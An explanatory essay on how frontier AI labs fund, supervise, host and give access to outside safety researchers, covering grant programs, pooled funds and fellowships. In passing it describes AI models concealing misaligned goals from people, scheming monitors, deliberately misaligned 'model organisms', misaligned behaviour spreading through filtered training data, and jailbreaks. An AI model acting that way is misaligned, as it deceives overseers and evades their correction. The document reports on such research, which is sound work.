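# The blurred boundary between frontier AI labs and outside safety researchers

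## What makes a researcher inside or outside a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, but the category has no clear boundary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit for safety work, had six members when *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) came out: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That list omits xAI, which trains the Grok models and which most people would count as a frontier lab. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who has begun such a training run is a frontier developer, and those with yearly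 revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It is one part of AI safety research, which also covers misuse and dangerous capabilities. Alignment is difficult because developers do not write a model's goals directly. They train the model and infer its goals from its behavior. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a rough taxonomy of how this goes wrong. A model can end up with goals other than the intended ones. It can have the right goals but lose them in conditions unlike its training, or its version of the goals can differ from the designers' in a way that only matters later. The most worrying failures, according to the essay, are those in which the system also acts to keep people from noticing.

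Much AI safety research carries a university or nonprofit affiliation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a list of 35 groups to gather AI safety papers. The list includes Anthropic, Google Research and Meta, as well as university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. People sort the work into "lab" and "outside" because secrecy at the labs would slow it down if outsiders do a large share of it and need the labs' models to do it.

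An AI Futures Project essay applies that worry to an extreme case, in which a company builds artificial general intelligence, defined as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The author guesses that three to nine months now pass between a new capability and its announcement, and expects the company's leaders to keep this one quiet for longer while they use it to speed up their own research. That would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the system is aligned. The author proposes giving at least ten thousand external researchers monitored API access to every model still in internal use. An API (application programming interface) lets outside programs send text to a model on the company's servers and receive its answer. The author thinks this kind of openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

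That multiplier is a guess, and it could be smaller for two reasons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the possibility that safety research goes best close to AI development, because researchers there understand the systems they are trying to make safe. In that case, insiders are already doing the most important work. Outsiders may also manage without the newest models. Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside a model, suits academics because it does not require the largest models, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). The harm from secrecy therefore depends on what each outside researcher relies on a lab for, which an affiliation does not show.

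### Five ties

A lab usually pays for its employees' research, directs it through a manager, gives them access to unreleased models, and decides whether the results are published. Other researchers can have some of these ties to a lab without the others, so whether they count as "inside" has to be assessed separately for each tie.

The easiest criterion to check is whether the researcher has a staff contract with the lab. The contract matters mostly for its conditions. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists in the technology industry generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Its cases come largely from social media companies, especially Meta, so they indicate what an employer can do but don't establish what frontier labs actually do.

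The test for funding is whether the project would stop or shrink if the lab stopped paying. The terms of the funding matter as well as its source. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve African projects that evaluate AI, counts evaluators as holding their own resources only if they control those resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. Philanthropic grants meet this standard, but credits from a company that sells model access meet it only in part. A lab grant with a signed two-year term might be as secure as a foundation's, but it would still come from a company with a stake in the findings.

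A funder can also influence a field without pressuring anyone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company picks scientists whose views and methods already suit it from a varied pool, pays them and otherwise leaves them alone. Each resulting paper can be honest while the field as a whole tilts in the company's favor, so a test that looks at one project at a time will miss the effect.

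A researcher is supervised when someone at the lab chooses the question or has the last word on the method, whether or not the researcher is a named author. Adan and colleagues distinguish the authority to set an evaluation's rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from contributing material under rules that others have set. Their opening example is a 2025 exercise in which national AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and became co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. That example involves governments, but a junior researcher who carries out a lab employee's project is in a similar position.

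Access ties a researcher to a lab when the work needs something that only the lab can provide. Ordinary use of a public API barely counts, since the lab sells it to everyone, although the lab can still close an account. Internal access counts fully. It means the use of unreleased models, training data, internal code, staff systems or a model's weights, which are the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model behaves. Few outsiders have it. Most evaluators get only "black-box" API access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which means that they see only the model's inputs and outputs. They depend on the companies' goodwill even for that. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) describes whoever grants access to scrutineers as holding "de-facto veto power" over their work.

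Open-weight models offer a way around the problem because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, although *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. A company cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so a researcher with a copy on a university server can keep studying the model without anyone's permission.

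The last tie is control over publication, meaning whether the lab can stop a paper from appearing. Some arrangements give the lab partial control. For evaluators who work inside a lab, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the lab have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Under those terms the lab could not block a paper, but it nearly could if it alone decided what was sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to hosting independent evaluators, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

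### Three researchers under the tests

Three invented researchers have different ties to labs. A professor runs a university group that studies open-weight models, and a lab's grant pays for two of her doctoral students, much as Amazon's research awards support academic work on alignment. A fellow receives a stipend from a lab for a fixed term. His mentor, a lab employee, proposed the project and supervises it, but the fellow works only with publicly available models, and his agreement lets the lab withhold the paper. An evaluator is paid by a nonprofit that takes no money from labs. She spends several weeks inside a lab testing the systems that monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), as a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did for three weeks at Anthropic in 2026.

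| Test | Professor | Fellow | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: does the researcher have a staff contract with the lab? | No | No | No |
| Money: would the project stop or shrink without the lab's payments? | It would shrink | It would stop | No |
| Supervision: does the lab choose the question or settle the method? | No | Yes | No, though the lab must agree to the scope |
| Access: does the work need something only the lab can hand over? | No | No | Yes |
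| Publication: could the lab stop the paper from appearing? | No | Yes | No, though it can redact secrets |

None of the three works for the lab, so a count by employer would class all their papers as outside work. That classification is a poor guide to whether they are independent enough to judge the lab, or to whether secrecy would shut them out.

A researcher is independent of a lab if they have no ties to it that could bias their judgment. The fellow is not independent, because the lab pays him, chose his topic and can keep his results from being published, so nobody should rely on him for a verdict on that lab's safety. His research may still be good. If he finds a training method that makes models more honest, other people can test it on the same public models.

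Whether the professor's grant matters depends on what people ask her to do. It seems unlikely to distort an experiment on another company's open-weight model. But if a legislative committee asks her whether her funder's safety measures are adequate, the committee ought to know about the grant. A funding tie that is harmless in research that improves a technique can be a serious problem in research that judges a company. People arguing about industry funding often overlook this distinction.

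The evaluator is the hardest to place because she fits some published standards but not others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes developers who test their own models, contractors who test for them, and third parties, whose value lies partly in "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". She has no commercial entanglement, but access to a lab's internal systems requires a signed agreement, and on a strict reading that would disqualify her and every other outsider who has had such access. NASA's rule for software on which astronauts' lives depend is more workable. As *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes it, a separate team does the checking, with its own managers and budget. The evaluator would meet all of these conditions. Where nonprofits cannot cover the cost, the paper proposes a pooled fund to which all participating labs contribute,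 so that no lab pays its own evaluators.

Even so, whoever pays the evaluator, the lab may not invite her back for the next model if she publishes a harsh report. Adan and colleagues treat independent evaluation as requiring freedom from undue influence, the ability to run and repeat the tests, and the means to keep going over time. The evaluator knows the risk as she writes, but it is hard to tell how much this softens evaluators' reports in practice, since what they leave out is never published.

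Whether secrecy would shut a researcher out depends almost entirely on access. The fellow has more ties to the lab than the other two, but those ties would not protect him. If the lab kept its newest models for internal use, he would lose access when paying customers did, even though the lab funds him and his mentor there talks to him every week. His mentor could ask for an exception, but someone at the lab would have to grant it.

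The professor would notice nothing at first, because her copies of the models stay on her server. But if companies stopped releasing the weights of new models, her results would come to describe older and older systems. That may be tolerable for some interpretability work, but probably not for work on how the most capable models conceal their behaviour, if only the newest models are capable enough to do it.

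The evaluator can already use systems that the public cannot, so her access would not change if the lab delayed its releases. If the lab or a government restricted internal systems to staff, her work would end immediately, because she has no public version of those systems to use instead.

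## Lab money in university and nonprofit safety research

A lab's money can reach a university or nonprofit in several ways, and the terms differ a good deal. The lab can run its own grant competition or pay into a pooled fund, in which several donors combine their money and another organization picks the winners. Its employees and shareholders can also give away their own money, with or without the company's involvement.

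| Question | Lab's own grants | Pooled fund | Personal giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the topics? | The lab | The organization that runs the fund | The donor, or a fund the donor chooses |
| Who selects the recipients? | A panel that the lab appoints | The fund's panel, sometimes with scores from the backers | The donor, or the fund's staff |
| What does the recipient owe? | The deliverables in the lab's call | Regular reports and a licence to use the results | Nothing, if the gift is unrestricted |
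| Who may publish? | Depends on the grant agreement | Depends on which backer's agreement applies | The recipient, unless the gift has conditions |

### Grants that a lab awards itself

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), the company chose the subject, and a panel of "internal researchers and experts" chose the winners. Applicants had less than three weeks to respond, and more than 1,000 did. By late January OpenAI had notified the winners, but its announcement did not name them or say how many there were.

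OpenAI said successful projects would produce datasets, tests or scoring rubrics, or practical findings, such as how symptoms of mental illness appear in a particular culture or which slang terms automatic filters miss. The results were meant to inform OpenAI's own safety work as well as the wider field. Such work is closer to commissioned product research than the phrase "independent research" suggests, though a company has good reason to pay for it. The announcement doesn't include the grant agreement, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could delay or block a paper.

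The company also had a stake in the subject. Newsday reported when the call opened that OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused harmful delusions in people with no history of mental health problems. OpenAI invited work on risks as well as benefits, but a study of whether ChatGPT contributed to particular deaths might help the plaintiffs, and OpenAI's panel would decide whether to fund it. There is no evidence that the panel rejected anyone for that reason, but outsiders can't check without knowing which applicants it funded and which it rejected.

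An older program, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, was larger and closer to alignment research. OpenAI launched the $10 million program in December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, since one aim was to bring new people into the field.

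OpenAI invited proposals on topics from its Superalignment project, an effort to align AI systems much smarter than people. These included weak-to-strong generalization, which concerns whether a weak supervisor can safely train a stronger model, and scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people check the work of other AI. OpenAI also invited proposals on other subjects, such as honesty and resistance to attack. Even so, a professor looking for funding would have had an obvious reason to move toward the company's research plan.

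It is hard to find out what the program achieved. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, and in June 2026 the program's page was still the launch notice, with no list of awards or results. OpenAI may still have paid out money. Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, so someone could compile a partial list of awards from the acknowledgements.

OpenAI has been more open about a later set of grants. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI would share $1 million. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. OpenAI had asked for the proposals in its own policy document, so it set the agenda here too, but readers of a think tank's report can at least find out that OpenAI funded it.

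### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a much larger pooled fund, the Alignment Project, which it launched on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders. OpenAI, Microsoft and several other donors joined in February 2026, which took the total to £27 million.

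OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government gave no figures for Anthropic, Microsoft or AWS, so the companies' combined share is more than a fifth, but how much more is unknown.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set the topics and ran the selection. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, including up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI listed five criteria: relevance to its research priorities, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and the team's ability to deliver. AISI researchers, called research sponsors, reviewed these submissions and then spent three or four weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets. A separate panel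 assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors did not sit on the panel because they might favor projects they had helped to write.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, about one in 13 applicants but more than half of the shortlist. AISI's own staff rejected most applicants before the independent panel saw any proposals, so if anyone steered the choice of topics, it was probably AISI.

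The backers had one way to affect the outcome. Under the guidance, each of them could review and score the full applications by its own criteria, and AISI would take these reviews into account in its final decisions. Anthropic and AWS were backers from the start, so they could have done this in the first round, but it is unclear whether they did.

OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant "does not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". According to the company, the money only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could afford. This is plausible because AISI had planned to decide on full applications in November 2025, three months before OpenAI joined, and OpenAI described a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. However, the claim covers only that round. As a member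 of the coalition, OpenAI would have the same right to score applications in any later round.

The average award was about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would pay for roughly a dozen of the 60 projects. Alignment Project grantees may sign separate agreements with different backers, so the money isn't entirely pooled. If it were, no grantee could know whether OpenAI had funded their project, and nobody would have a particular reason to please the company.

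The government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes AISI, has published a model agreement for the projects it funds itself. The researcher reports every month and is paid in arrears. The researcher owns the results, but the department gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use them to support other projects. Grantees need the department's permission to accept additional money for the same work, so it could stop them from accepting a top-up from a lab.

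The agreement has no clause requiring the department's approval for research papers, and research grants can cover the costs of publishing results. Grantees must keep the department's confidential information secret. The definition of that information is broad and includes information the parties develop during the project, but the duty of secrecy covers only information belonging to the department.

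The department can also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice. A grant on these terms would fail Adan and colleagues' test of whether evaluators hold their own resources. Public money isn't necessarily more secure than a lab's, though it may carry fewer conflicts of interest.

The terms may differ for projects that other backers fund. AISI told applicants that it would probably decide publication restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money. It expected ordinary reporting rules for grants, and possibly further limits on commercial or sensitive information for venture capital funding. It also advised applicants to ask the funder about any requirements before releasing results. OpenAI's announcement says the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer its grant, but doesn't describe the terms for researchers.

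Labs are also connected to the fund through its seven advisers. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expect the advisers to guide the fund's direction and research focus. One adviser, Sydney Levine, is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, although Google isn't among the listed backers. Another is Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the 60 grants. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and nothing suggests that Bengio influenced that award. But the field is small, and some of the people best qualified to advise a fund will also have good reasons to apply to it.

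In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government announced a second round of *The Alignment Project* for that summer. By August, AISI described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely on the project's page, without giving a reason there, though it still expected to run other academic grants. AISI had recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, so some first-round teams will soon need other funding, and a lab's own grant program may be the easiest source.

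### The AI Safety Fund

The effect of pooling also depends on who manages the fund, which can change. In late 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. The fund had more than $10 million, and an outside organization, the Meridian Institute, managed it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum, which is the companies' own association, then took over the fund directly, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

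The Forum announced 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. That could be sensible, but the Forum, as the companies' association, will now decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

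Some of the recipients study the kind of AI models the companies build. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received money to build monitors that detect scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. SecureBio received a grant to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The nonprofit FAR.AI is also a recipient. A grant from four competing companies and several foundations ties an evaluator less closely to any one lab than a payment from that lab would, but it would do little to protect the independence of an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the whole industry.

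### Gifts from lab employees and shareholders

The largest sums may eventually come from individuals. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven of Anthropic's cofounders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes put each cofounder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, so the pledges would be worth about $21 billion. Fortune noted that this estimate didn't reflect talks that would nearly double the company's valuation. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that employees had also pledged shares "worth billions at current prices" and that the company would match their donations.

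These are pledges rather than completed gifts, and Amodei presented them as an answer to extreme concentrations of wealth. How much will go to AI safety is unknown, but even 1% of the cofounders' pledges would be about $200 million, more than five times the size of the Alignment Project.

Donors may also let someone else choose the recipients. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes one likely destination, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna used it to give away their fortune, and it has funded AI safety since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. It now has separate funds for causes such as AI safety and global health, which are open to other donors. A lab employee who gives to one of these funds chooses the cause but doesn't have to choose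 the projects. A university group might then receive money that came from Anthropic shares without a lab's name appearing in the paperwork.

Shareholders who don't work at a lab are even harder to classify. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and the Frontier Model Forum lists him among the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic partners. That description is fair because he gave his own money, but a tally that separated the four companies from the philanthropists would not show that he had invested in one of those companies.

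METR, the evaluator whose staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic, has one of the strictest policies on money from labs and their staff among nonprofits that evaluate labs. It has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that frontier lab employees make or direct, a rule it repeats to prospective donors in *Why donate?*. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute.

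METR's rule used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She explained that METR has to hire people who could work at a lab in order to assess that lab's safety arguments, and that lab salaries were rising very fast. A ban on employees' gifts therefore makes fundraising harder, because it excludes many of the wealthy people who care most about METR's work.

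Even the stricter rule has gaps. METR's wording of it for donors covers employees but not investors. METR also receives grants from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. If a lab employee gave to a general fund and its staff independently chose METR, the rule would seem to permit the gift because the employee hadn't directed it. That may be the right result, since the employee would have no influence over METR and METR might never learn who the donor was.

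Groups that refuse lab money can still have other ties to the labs. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but makes heavy use of free access to the labs' models.

### How far pooling protects research from its funders

The common worry about lab money is the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, and a lab's own grant program makes such selection easy. OpenAI chose mental health as the topic, asked for outputs it could use, and judged the proposals itself. The result could be a literature on how to improve ChatGPT's responses, with little on whether distressed people should be using it.

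A pooled fund gives a lab less control over who receives its money. OpenAI could not pick a friendly professor for the Alignment Project's first round, because AISI had already reviewed the proposals. The funded projects also don't look like extensions of any company's product plan. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, and a Stanford team is working on training methods with more predictable outcomes. OpenAI argues for funding outsiders because labs have no particular advantage in many kinds of theoretical work, and because the field needs ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

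Even a fair panel can choose only among proposals that fit the fund's scope. The Alignment Project funds research on reducing the risks from misaligned AI, mainly on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A proposal to audit one company's safety claims, or to examine whether companies should build such systems at all, would probably not qualify. Labs may not have influenced this scope, since a government that wants to benefit from AI might well choose it anyway. Still, a lab can back the fund knowing that the money is unlikely to pay for research into its own conduct.

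Labs can also influence a fund by leaving it. A company that disliked the results of one round could decline to pay for the next, without pressuring any reviewer, and AISI would have to find the money elsewhere or fund fewer projects. AISI also has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. It advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants and has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

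Critics of lab funding have not shown what would have happened without the money. If OpenAI had not contributed, perhaps a dozen of the 60 projects would have gone unfunded, and it isn't obvious that the field would have been less biased. The critics need to show that lab money displaces other research, for instance by drawing professors away from questions they would otherwise have studied. Studies of other industries have measured such effects, but the announcements of these grant programs aren't enough to show whether they occur in AI safety. The rejected proposals and each backer's scores would help.

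This money gives researchers little access to a lab's systems. The Alignment Project offers cash, cloud computing, API credits and advice from AISI's researchers, but not internal access to its backers' models. OpenAI says research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power is often difficult for independent researchers.

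## Fellowships and mentorship by lab employees

In a fellowship, an outside researcher works full time for a few months on a project supervised by a lab employee, and the lab usually pays a stipend and the computing bills. Many fellows are new to AI safety, so a mentor can affect what they study and how they study it far more than a grant panel could.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic started its Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who were to begin six months of safety research in March 2025. The company mainly wanted mid-career engineers and scientists who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year and had concluded that supporting such people sped up work on its own safety priorities. More than 200 fellows have taken part, and the term is now four months.

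Applications for Anthropic's fellowships starting in May or July 2026 were due by January 12. Constellation, a nonprofit with a research center in Berkeley, ran the applications and interviews for Anthropic. Candidates gave references, took technical tests and discussed research. They needed fluent Python and four free months, but not a PhD, a publication or machine learning experience. They also needed the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic didn't sponsor visas for fellows. Anthropic's description of a strong candidate included an interest in working there full-time.

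Each fellow then chooses a project from ideas pitched by Anthropic's researchers and develops it with a mentor. The 2026 call listed 15 possible mentors, including Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024. The topics included scalable oversight, interpretability, AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally) and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study how misalignment arises.

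The 2026 terms gave each fellow $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 over the four months. At those rates 200 fellows would cost about $25 million, more than twice what the AI Safety Fund began with. The actual total is probably different, since the first cohort stayed for six months. Fellows can work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, and Anthropic expects them to use mainly open-source models and public APIs.

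Many interesting experiments don't require a lab's unreleased models. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and other fellows, whose mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic, studied "subliminal learning". They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no visible connection with them. Misaligned behavior spread in the same way, even after the researchers had rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. An experiment like this does require models that the researcher can train.

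Some fellows' work has been directly useful to Anthropic. One developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, using only a handful of example attacks. Anthropic describes the method as a key component of its protections for models at its AI Safety Level 3, a tier that requires stricter safeguards. Other fellows published tools that any researcher can use to trace the steps inside a supported model that lead to a particular answer.

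Anthropic said at the launch that fellows would not officially be its employees. Its public calls don't cover what fellows must keep confidential, who owns their code and results, or whether the company reviews papers before they appear. These terms would help show how much control Anthropic has, and they are presumably in the agreements that fellows sign. Anthropic wants a public output from every project, so it has little reason to block papers routinely. Still, up to a third of its fellows have published nothing from their fellowships, and outsiders can't tell whether those projects failed, are unfinished or drew an objection from Anthropic. The company could clear up much of this by publishing its standard agreement, as the British government did for the Alignment Project grants it funds itself.

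Anthropic's figures on fellows' outcomes have changed as the program has grown. An unofficial copy of an earlier Anthropic post, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% joined Anthropic full time. Anthropic's job advertisement for the 2026 cohorts stated that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, which isn't the same as joining. The newest call reports that over 65% of fellows have published and over 35% joined Anthropic.

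Publications may have fallen only because recent fellows haven't had time to finish their papers. The newer hiring figure of 35% is more informative than the older 40%, which was about five people if the first cohort was as small as Anthropic planned. If 150 fellows have now finished, 35% is more than 50 people. Anthropic says it has helped many others into full-time safety work elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. All of these counts are the company's own, and it hasn't published a list of fellows and their later jobs.

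The word "fellow" can also refer to someone with a much closer tie to a lab, so a reader who sees "Anthropic Fellow" on a CV would need to know which program it means. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes two other programs, one for experienced scientists and one for scholars in fields such as philosophy and law. These fellows will work on fixed-term contracts, normally at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and earn $100,000 to $167,000 over four months. According to Anthropic, datasets and tests produced by a pilot group of more than 20 now inform how it trains its AI model, Claude.

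### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's newer, very similar program runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI (2026) described it as a pilot to support "independent safety and alignment research". Fellows have OpenAI mentors, a stipend, computing support and API credits, but no access to internal systems. Each must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. The priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents, serious misuse, ethics and privacy. OpenAI invited applications from social scientists as well as engineers.

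Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reported that OpenAI's fellows would receive $3,850 a week, the same stipend as Anthropic's fellows, and up to $15,000 a month for computing, about the same budget as Anthropic's. OpenAI also offers its fellows space at Constellation, where Anthropic's Berkeley fellows work. Fellows of the two competitors may therefore share an office and can exchange advice that their mentors might not give each other.

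OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25. It does not appear to have published the first cohort's names, size or projects by early October, three weeks after the planned start. That isn't unusual for such a program, but it means the only evidence about the fellowship so far is OpenAI's own description.

The announcement of OpenAI's safety fellowship drew criticism for its timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it on April 6, hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and had dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its US tax filings. When they asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied that this was "not, like,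 a thing". Farrow pointed out the timing on social media.

The timing alone is weak evidence that the fellowship was a public relations exercise. OpenAI had already arranged a host, an application process and a ten-month timetable, so it must have planned the fellowship before that morning, although it may have chosen the day. The Next Web also made a more serious criticism, that the fellowship gives safety questions to outsiders who work at a distance from the company and does nothing to rebuild the teams OpenAI lost. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years. A fellow gets at most $15,000 a month for less than five months and can't see how OpenAI trains its next model. OpenAI still employs safety researchers who can mentor fellows, and fellows can add to the work of strong internal teams, but fellows can't replace those teams.

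### MATS

MATS is a nonprofit that places people with mentors for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Some mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Others come from the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, or the think tank RAND. MATS describes itself as "philanthropically-funded", so a lab employee can supervise a fellow who takes no money from a lab. The donors may include lab employees, however.

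MATS fellows earn less than the labs' fellows, though MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. The table lists MATS's terms for the cohort starting in January 2027.

| | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic | OpenAI | Philanthropic donors |
| Length | Four months | Just under five months | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 months more |
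| Stipend | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week | $6,400 a month |
| Computing budget | About $15,000 a month | Up to $15,000 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical projects |
| Mentors | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff | Staff of labs, government institutes and nonprofits |

At the start of 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years, with about 80% of alumni working directly in AI safety or security. According to an earlier MATS notice, the 80% figure covered only people who graduated before 2025. By late summer 2026, the program's website, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, listed 631 participants, more than 220 papers and 75% of alumni in the field.

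MATS doesn't publish a count of mentors by employer, but its pages are enough to estimate a minimum. MATS's *Anthropic* lists 11 mentors from that company, and its *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll* lists two from OpenAI. If all of them mentor in the same cohort, labs supply at least 13 of its roughly 100 mentors, and counting those from Google DeepMind would raise the number. Nine of the 11 Anthropic mentors are also among the 15 named in Anthropic's call for its own fellows. A newcomer who wants to work with Ethan Perez or Nicholas Carlini can therefore apply through either program, and the programs will differ mainly in who pays.

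The number of alumni at frontier labs is harder to find. MATS reported in 2025 that more than 200 alumni worked at organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, METR and Apollo Research, but it didn't say how many were at the first three, which are frontier labs. An unsigned analysis of a survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 includes a column for frontier labs, but its values are implausibly high. In one cohort, it lists all 18 respondents at frontier labs and 94% of them at AI safety organizations. Only 123 alumni answered the survey, and successful ones were more likely to do so, according to the analysis.

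The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 33% of the scholars MATS followed up about five months after the program were doing independent research, and 61% were working full time on AI safety. Constellation runs a comparable five-month program, Astra, with a stipend of about $8,000 a month. The post *Astra fellowship apply by May 3rd* reports that 80% of Astra's first cohort found full-time safety jobs, again without a breakdown by employer.

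### What mentors pass on

A mentor can help a newcomer decide which questions matter. Before he joined MATS, Thomas Larsen, who now works at the AI Futures Project, was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty. He liked the mathematics but had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. He estimates that he learned more than three times as fast at MATS, and says that afterwards he could concentrate on the most important problems. His mentors, John Wentworth and Nate Soares, do not appear among the lab staff in either program's lists, so newcomers can also get this kind of guidance from people outside the labs.

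Mentors also know which ideas have already failed. Papers mostly report experiments that worked, so a newcomer who relies on them may spend two months on an idea that several people have already abandoned. A lab employee has also seen failures inside the company. Confidentiality probably prevents her from describing them, but she can still advise a fellow to drop an idea, so he benefits from some of the lab's internal knowledge without having internal access. However, he has to take the advice on trust, and the lab may have dropped the idea because it was too expensive for a product.

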